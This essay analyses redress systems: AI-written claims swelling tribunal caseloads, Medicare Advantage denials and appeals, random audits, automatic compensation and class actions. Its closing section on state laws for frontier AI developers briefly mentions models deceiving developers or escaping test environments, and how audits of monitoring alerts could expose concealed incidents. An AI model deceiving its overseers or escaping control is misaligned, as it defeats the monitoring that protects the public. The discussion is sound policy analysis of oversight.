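At the Fair Work Commission, Hatcher says "the only reasonable inference" is that AI is the main cause of the growth in claims. He has a reasonable case. HFW's *Is ChatGPT the new paid agent?* reports that the increase is in long-standing kinds of claim, not in claims under the Commission's newer powers. Gadens' *The impact of generative AI on the Fair Work Commission* reports that dismissal claims used to follow the state of the labour market but no longer clearly do. In the Commission's survey, 40 percent of applicants in dismissal cases said they had used AI. But the survey only shows how people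 wrote their claims, and many who used AI would have filed without it.

The evidence that AI increased the number of complaints is weaker for the last two bodies in the table. In Capital Brief's *AI slop is clogging up Australia’s financial complaints system*, the financial complaints authority says AI-written complaints can cite law that doesn't apply in Australia, which explains why cases take longer but not why there are more of them. The British figures, from Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*, come with judges' warnings about AI but no estimate of how much of the rise it caused.

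### When a queue replaces a fee

Britain's tribunal fees once kept most workers with small claims from filing them. Claims are now free again and easy to write, but the backlog of individual cases grew by 55 percent to 64,000 in the year to March.

Suppose a tribunal receives and decides 1,000 claims a month. If filings rise by 39 percent and the number of judges stays the same, the backlog grows by 390 claims a month. After a year, the backlog is 4,680 claims larger and a new claimant waits almost five months longer. The wait keeps growing until the tribunal speeds up or enough people decide a claim isn't worth the delay.

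Queues and fees deter different people. A £390 fee stops a worker who is owed £500. A long wait stops a worker who needs the money for rent, or forces them into a cheap settlement, while the employer keeps the money. The wait does little to discourage someone whose chatbot wrote a hopeless claim in ten minutes, because waiting takes no effort. A queue therefore badly fails Nichols and Zeckhauser's condition for a useful ordeal, that it should weigh most on those with the weakest case for help. Unlike a fee, it also raises no money for more judges.

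For example, the Fair Work Commission's workload has grown by 75 percent in three years, and the Commission has to cut its budget by about 11 percent, according to QLS Proctor's *Fair Work Commission President reveals ‘perfect storm’ as AI, funding cuts hit* (2026).

Shah and Levy find that American federal courts still finish about the same share of self-represented cases within 180 days as they did before the pandemic. But these cases now create far more work for judges. By mid-2025, filings, orders and other docket entries in their first 180 days were up 158 percent per court, because there were more cases and entries per case rose 38 percent. Entries per case also rose 23 percent in cases with lawyers, which gives judges still more to read.

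### How institutions are responding

Some tribunals now ask people to disclose their use of AI. Since October 20, 2026, anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a document for the Fair Work Commission has to say so, check that the content is accurate and relevant, and confirm that witness evidence is in the witness's own words. Disclosure takes seconds, but most people without lawyers don't know enough to check a legal argument, so the rule requires them to learn some of what AI had let them skip.

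Others are changing how people file. *AI, admin, and accessibility* (McNamara, 2026) reports that the Commission has moved its unfair dismissal process online. In October 2025 the European Ombudsman stopped registering emailed complaints. It now sends a standard reply that explains what it can investigate and directs people to an online form. The share of complaints outside its powers fell from about 67 percent to 47 percent.

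The form is a more promising ordeal than a fee or a queue because its questions are easy for someone with a valid complaint and hard for someone who has come to the wrong place. But part of the improvement comes from the office no longer recording the emails. The office also doesn't report how many people with valid complaints received the standard reply and gave up.

A stricter approach is to limit individuals. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to suspend people who keep filing unfounded complaints. Under an Australian bill of June 2026, if the Commission dismissed a person's claim as frivolous, vexatious or hopeless, it could require them to get permission before filing again, after giving them a chance to respond. In the United States, federal judge Patrick Schiltz went further with a litigant named Sauve, who had used ChatGPT and Claude to refile a dismissed case with 50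 additional documents. Schiltz ordered the court to shred, without telling Sauve, anything else he sends, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork*. Such orders save time for other litigants, but they make it harder for the people under them to seek redress if they are later wronged.

Institutions could also use AI to read AI-written submissions. The Fair Work Commission uses AI to sort workplace agreements for its staff but rules out generative AI for making decisions, according to APS AI Tracker's *Fair Work Commission*. The European Ombudsman has explored using AI to summarize long documents. Shah and Levy raise the possibility of a new lower court that would sort the simplest cases mostly with AI. That could shorten the queue, but a computer might then reject a person's appeal against another computer's decision. The court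 would need a check that happens without anyone requesting it, such as having judges re-examine a random sample of the rejected cases.

### Whether more complaints correct more errors

The hopeful view is that AI has made scarce legal help abundant. Federal court records partly support this. Settlements within 180 days in self-represented cases rose from roughly 390 to more than 900 a quarter. The success rate per case hardly changed, but many more people got a settlement. Cohen-Sasson adds that a hearing can be valuable even to people who lose.

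The opposing view is that AI shifts the burden from writing complaints to reading them, and that this burden falls on the public and other complainants. Whether this cancels the benefit depends on whether the institution can decide more cases. Suppose half of the 1,000 monthly claims in the earlier example were valid, but only a fifth of the 390 new ones are. The number of valid claims rises from 500 to 578 a month. If the tribunal still decided only 1,000 claims a month, in the order they arrive, it would eventually reach only about 416 valid ones, so fewer wronged people would get a remedy even though more complained. If it could decide all 1,390, it would correct 78 more errors a month than before.

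Federal courts have so far managed to decide more cases, while the Fair Work Commission is trying to do so with less money. But extra capacity would not help people whose valid appeals fail for other reasons. Minority homeowners in Indianapolis, for example, filed more appeals after receiving a guide but won no more reductions.

AI drafting may help most with appeals against health insurers. These appeals cost little or nothing to file, and the evidence is usually already in the doctor's records. A chatbot can draft an appeal from the refusal letter, the policy and the records. Asking a doctor to correct and sign that draft is much easier than persuading a busy office to write one. If twice as many Medicare Advantage refusals led to an appeal as in 2024, and the additional appeals succeeded half as often as the existing ones, the share of refusals reversed would rise from 9.3 percent to about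 14 percent.

Wrong refusals would then also become less profitable. For the insurer in the earlier example, if the correction rate doubled, the penalty needed to cancel the profit would fall by more than half.

Glennette Kell won an appeal over her nursing care and soon received another denial, a problem that faster drafting wouldn't have solved. Insurers can use language models too. If software makes appeals cheap for them to contest, they will have less reason to give in, and some patients who would now win may lose.

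## Safeguards that do not depend on the affected person

AI can make a complaint easier to write, but somebody still has to decide to complain. Other safeguards, such as random audits, also reach people who don't complain. In the first week of June 2019, 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers wrongly refused about 1,600 requests for care, and three months later they had reversed only about a fifth of those refusals. Government auditors discovered this by checking about 250 randomly chosen files, and nobody could have worked it out from the number of appeals.

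### Automatic forwarding

When a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects any part of a patient's appeal, it must send the file to an independent reviewer, according to *Reconsideration by Part C Independent Review Entity (IRE)* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. The patient doesn't have to file anything more. The reviewer has 72 hours to decide an urgent case, 30 days for most other care the patient is waiting for, and 60 days for a disputed payment.

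Patients with HealthCare.gov plans have to request external review themselves, and in 2024 they did so after only about 4 percent of the appeals they lost. Some of the other appeals involved disputes that external reviewers don't handle. In Medicare Advantage, every lost appeal goes to external review automatically unless the insurer dismisses it without deciding it, in which case the patient has 65 days to object.

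The reviewer received 165,000 cases in 2022 and overturned about 5,000 of the denials, or 3 percent, down from 7.1 percent in 2016, according to the Commonwealth Fund's *More Medicare Advantage Beneficiaries Are Filing Appeals for Denied Services or Treatments*. The rate may be low because insurers correct most of their mistakes at the first appeal. But the insurer also supplies the file, and a patient who doesn't have to do anything may not think to add a doctor's letter.

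Forwarding may achieve more as a threat, because CMS gives plans public star ratings and an insurer's rating suffers when the reviewer overrules it. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests that insurers may reverse a denial to avoid this. The table shows how insurers handled requests for care after a hospital stay, with average costs from traditional Medicare.

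| Facility | Cost of a stay | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | $43,000 | 65% | 36% | 36% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | $24,000 | 54% | 31% | 43% |
| Skilled nursing facility | $16,000 | 12% | 18% | 95% |

Insurers gave in most often when the care was cheapest, as one would expect if they weigh the cost of care against their rating. The requests for expensive care may also have been weaker.

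The main limitation of forwarding denials to the reviewer is that somebody has to file the first appeal. In 2024 patients and doctors did not appeal about 3.6 million prior authorization denials, or 88.5 percent of the total. Insurers fully upheld about 91,000 of the appealed denials, so forwarding reached only slightly more than 2 percent of all denials. Sending every denial to the reviewer would close this gap, but would give the reviewer about 25 times as many cases as in 2022.

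### Human review before the decision

A cheaper option is to have a person at the company check each refusal before it goes out. Medicare Advantage insurers already have to do this when they deny care as medically unnecessary. A doctor or another qualified professional must review the denial, according to ACAAI's guide for allergists, *Medicare Advantage appeals process explained*. This protects every patient, as long as the reviewer actually looks at the case.

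ProPublica and The Capitol Forum obtained internal records of how doctors at the insurer Cigna reviewed claims. Software compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of approved tests and flagged any mismatch. According to former employees, doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the files. They denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending ten minutes on each claim would have required about 150 doctors working full-time for those two months.

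Cigna denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said the system speeds up payment for routine tests and applies only after patients have received care, so it never prevents treatment.

A genuine review can protect patients even if the reviewer never disagrees with the software, because it makes denying a claim more expensive. Former executives said an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so insurers often found it cheaper to pay small claims. Cigna estimated that automating denials of one nerve test would save $2.4 million a year on 17,800 claims, or about $135 each. If a proper review had cost $200, Cigna would have lost $65 on each of those denials. However, insurers would also pay for some useless tests, and customers would bear the cost through their premiums.

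*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for a person to oversee an algorithm's decisions. Most of the research it reviews suggests that people can't do this reliably. Green argues that such policies make flawed software look safe and let agencies and vendors blame junior staff when it fails.

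Michigan's record is slightly more encouraging. Its fraud findings were wrong about half as often when staff had some involvement, though the agency may have given staff different kinds of cases.

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and then obtain public approval before using it. Michigan might have discovered its averaging error if it had been required to test the software on old cases first. But public approval can become a formality too, so regulators would still need to check reviewers once the system is running. They could insert refusals they know to be wrong and count how many the reviewers stop. This would expose a doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds, as one former Cigna doctor described, because that doctor would sign the inserted refusals too.

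### Random audits

Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 randomly chosen refusals out of the 100,000 by the insurer in the earlier example and finds that 200 are wrong. The estimated error rate is 20 percent, with a margin of error of 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share found wrong and n is the number of files:

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8/1,000) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points.

The auditor can therefore be 95 percent confident that between 17.5 and 22.5 percent of all the refusals are wrong. The margin of error is largest when half the decisions are wrong, at 3.1 points. It would be almost the same for an insurer with four million refusals. But the insurer's 1,000 appeals and 800 reversals were consistent with any error rate from 0.8 to 99.8 percent.

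*Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) describes an audit of this kind by the US health department's Office of Inspector General. The auditors sampled 250 of the 12,452 prior authorization denials that the 15 insurers issued in one week, and excluded three as ineligible. Specialists checked whether each request met Medicare's rules. If the dispute was medical, a doctor read the patient's records, and the auditors called the denial wrong only if a panel of three doctors agreed that the care was necessary.

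| | Share of denials | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 13.3% | 8.9–19.3% |
| Wrong, and reversed within three months | 2.8% | 1.4–5.7% |

Dividing the second estimate by the first gives a correction rate of about 21 percent. This figure is rough because the sample had only a handful of reversals, and some patients may have won later. But nobody had appealed any of the wrong denials in the sample that the insurers had not reversed.

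One of the patients, aged 69, still had pain and weakness in one hand five months after a fall. The insurer refused an MRI because the patient had not had an X-ray first, although Medicare has no such rule and an X-ray can miss damage to muscles and ligaments. The patient appealed and won. Another patient, who had cancer, waited five weeks for a scan.

Appeal figures for nursing facilities show how much less one can learn without a random sample. Patients appealed 18 percent of the denials issued in June 2024 and won 95 percent of those appeals, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*. Even if every appeal had the right outcome, between 17 and 99 percent of the denials could have been wrong, because 82 percent were never appealed. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth handled half of the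 requests, and patients won 97 percent of their appeals against its denials. Reviewing a few hundred of its unappealed denials, chosen at random, would show whether they were wrong as often.

An audit is cheap. If each file took two hours of professional time at $200 an hour, checking 1,000 files would cost $400,000, or $4 per refusal when averaged over all the insurer's refusals. Medicare already estimates its improper payments to these insurers each year. CMS's *Part C Improper Payment Measure* puts them at 6.09 percent of payments in 2023, or about $23.7 billion. CMS also audits samples of denials, but only at some insurers each year.

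An audit directly corrects only the mistakes it finds, which in the example is 200 out of 20,000. To protect everyone else, it has to lead to a penalty or a change in the rules. The insurer kept $19.2 million from wrong refusals. If a regulator fined it $1,000 for each of the 17,500 errors at the low end of the estimate, it would lose $17.5 million of that.

The insurer would then have good reason to dispute the auditor's standard. If auditors caught every wrong refusal but also marked 5 percent of the correct ones as wrong, they would report an error rate of 24 percent when the true rate was 20, and a larger sample would not fix this. The Inspector General acknowledged that some of the denials it had counted as wrong were based on stricter criteria, and that Medicare's guidance was too vague to determine whether insurers could use them.

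### Payment without a claim

Some broadband and landline companies in the United Kingdom pay customers compensation without their having to ask for it. Since April 2026 the fixed rates have been £32.31 for a missed engineer's appointment, £10.34 a day for a late repair to a lost connection and £6.46 a day for a late start to a new service, according to ISPreview's *Ofcom Raise UK Consumer Compensation Payments for Broadband ISP Woes* (2026).

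The scheme began in April 2019. Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, compared in *Improving compensation for landline and broadband customers* (2020) the payments made before and after that date. The 2022 total in the table comes from Ofcom's *Compensation amounts related to the automatic compensation scheme*.

| Period | Compensation paid |
|---|---|
| Six months before the scheme, all companies | about £8 million |
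| July–December 2019, five companies | £20.7 million |
| 2022 | £60 million |
| 2023 | £67 million |
| 2024 | £63 million |

Five companies paid more than two and a half times as much as the whole industry had paid before. Some of the increase may come from larger payments rather than more people being paid. In 2024 companies made about a million payments, averaging £63, an amount few people would go through a complaints procedure to get.

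The total is still less than half of the £142 million a year that Ofcom had predicted, according to ITPro's *Ofcom reveals automatic compensation for ripped-off broadband customers*. Not every company has joined, and service has improved, with fewer missed appointments and faster installations. Companies may also be failing to pay some of what they owe. The totals don't show how much of the gap each explanation accounts for.

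Paying automatically requires accurate records. One company complained that Openreach, which runs much of the network, was not always telling it when customers were due money, and Openreach then made additional payments. Customers who lose service still have to report it, and those with unusually large losses have to ask for more than the standard amount. The scheme is voluntary, and ISPreview reports that the cost and technical demands discourage smaller companies from joining.

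Ofcom chose these failures because companies can define and measure them clearly. A missed appointment appears in a company's records, but a lender often has no record that a credit score was wrong. A similar scheme could work where a company has already admitted a mistake. An insurer that reverses a denial knows how long the patient waited. According to KFF, denials delayed care after a hospital stay by five to six days on average. At $100 a day, the insurer would owe the patient $500 to $600 for a delay of that length, and the patient would not have to file a separate claim. But the insurer might reverse fewer denials to avoid paying, so the scheme would work best where an independent reviewer makes the final decision.

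### When someone else brings the case

Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland doctor, had to appeal twice before Cigna paid for a $350 blood test, a process that ended more than seven months after the test. Hardly anyone would sue over that amount, but a class action combines many small claims. If a lawsuit costs $5 million and covers 100,000 patients, that is $50 per patient. Most of the patients don't have to do anything until there is money to claim.

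Two patients are suing Cigna on behalf of others over its batch denials, in a case that began in July 2023 (Georgetown Law, *Kisting-Leung et al. v. Cigna Corporation et al*). In 2025 a judge allowed part of the case to proceed, citing Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). A promise of human review can therefore help patients in court even if the company didn't keep it.

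But the lawsuit is slow. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed to keep arguing until March 2027 over whether the case can cover other patients. The court had scheduled the trial for November 30, 2027, more than four years after the case began.

Lawyers also need a way to get paid. Fee-shifting laws make a losing company pay the winner's legal costs, so a lawyer can afford to take a case worth less than the legal work costs. But if a lawyer does $10,000 of work on a case with an 80 percent chance of success, the average payment is $8,000. Unless the court awards extra or someone else contributes, fee-shifting covers the lawyer's work only in cases that are almost certain to succeed.

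A government could instead fund advocates to look for wrongly refused patients. At ten minutes a file, nine full-time advocates could read all 100,000 refusals in the earlier example in about a year. If they recognized half of the 20,000 wrong refusals, appealed them and won 80 percent of the appeals, they would correct 8,000 errors, compared with 800 when patients had to appeal for themselves. The advocates would need a legal right to see the files, and some patients would object to a stranger reading their medical records.

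Some public bodies, such as the European Ombudsman, can investigate without waiting for a complaint. Similarly, no patient had to request the Inspector General's audit. But if such bodies use complaints to decide where to look, they may never examine a system when the people it harms rarely complain.

### Duties on AI developers

The most serious dangers from advanced AI may affect people who have never used the system and could not complain in time. Several US states therefore require developers to act. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) summarize the laws in the table.

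| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty compared here | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Have an independent audit every year |
| When does it start? | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | 2028 |
| Who has to notice a problem first? | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | The developer or the auditor |

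California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition includes a loss of control over a model that results in injury or death, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe substantially more likely. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it might not have qualified.

Incident reporting doesn't require a victim to complain, but it usually requires the company to report itself. California also lets members of the public report incidents, which helps if the harm is visible. Hugging Face, for example, could notice an attack on its own systems. But if a model escaped its test environment and staff stopped it before it reached anyone else, probably only the developer would know.

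A developer that hides an incident risks a fine, but the risk may be small. New York's law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. If the chance of discovery were 10 percent, the expected fine would be at most $100,000. Bad publicity could easily cost a developer of that size more than the fine, which gives it a reason to interpret "critical" narrowly. An employee could expose the omission, but would then face the risks of whistleblowing.

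An independent auditor can look for unreported incidents without risking a job or equity at the company. Suppose a developer's monitoring system raises 10,000 alerts in a year and staff wrongly dismiss 20 that they should have reported. If the auditor reads 500 alerts at random, each alert has a 5 percent chance of being read, and the auditor has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one of the 20. If staff wrongly dismissed only one alert, the chance of finding it is 5 percent. Random checks can therefore reveal a pattern of concealment but will probably miss a single disaster, so the auditor should also read all of the most serious alerts.

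The auditor can examine only what the company has recorded, and if the company chooses and pays the auditor, a harsh report could lose them next year's contract. A regulator could reduce both problems by choosing the auditor and by testing the monitoring system directly. In such a test, engineers would stage a harmless incident and check whether it reaches the people responsible for reporting it.

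### Combining automatic safeguards with appeals

Automatic safeguards can leave out facts the affected person knows, for example that investigators cleared a tenant of the violations in a landlord's file. They also give that person no chance to be heard.

These safeguards also depend on the regulator acting. In 2018 the Inspector General recommended that CMS improve its oversight of appeals data and give patients clear information about insurers' serious violations, but CMS still had not done so by March 2022. The audit of June 2019 denials took almost three years to appear. An individual appeal can succeed even when the regulator has lost interest or funding.

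When a regulator acts, it can help people who never appealed. The 2022 audit found that insurers were refusing care under criteria that weren't in Medicare's own rules. CMS agreed to issue guidance, and starting with 2024 coverage, a federal rule required insurers to use the same criteria as traditional Medicare, according to KFF. The share of requests denied still rose from 6.4 percent in 2023 to 7.7 percent in 2024. The additional denials may have been correct, so the increase doesn't show that the rule failed, but finding out whether they were correct would require another audit.

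Appeals and automatic safeguards can be combined. An auditor checking 1,000 decisions could write to the people involved and ask what the file leaves out, while still deciding the cases of those who don't reply. When a successful appeal exposes a flaw in software or in a general rule, the law could also require the organization to find and correct every other decision with the same flaw. Under such a law, Australia's welfare agency would have had to review every debt based on averaging after Terry Carney's first ruling.
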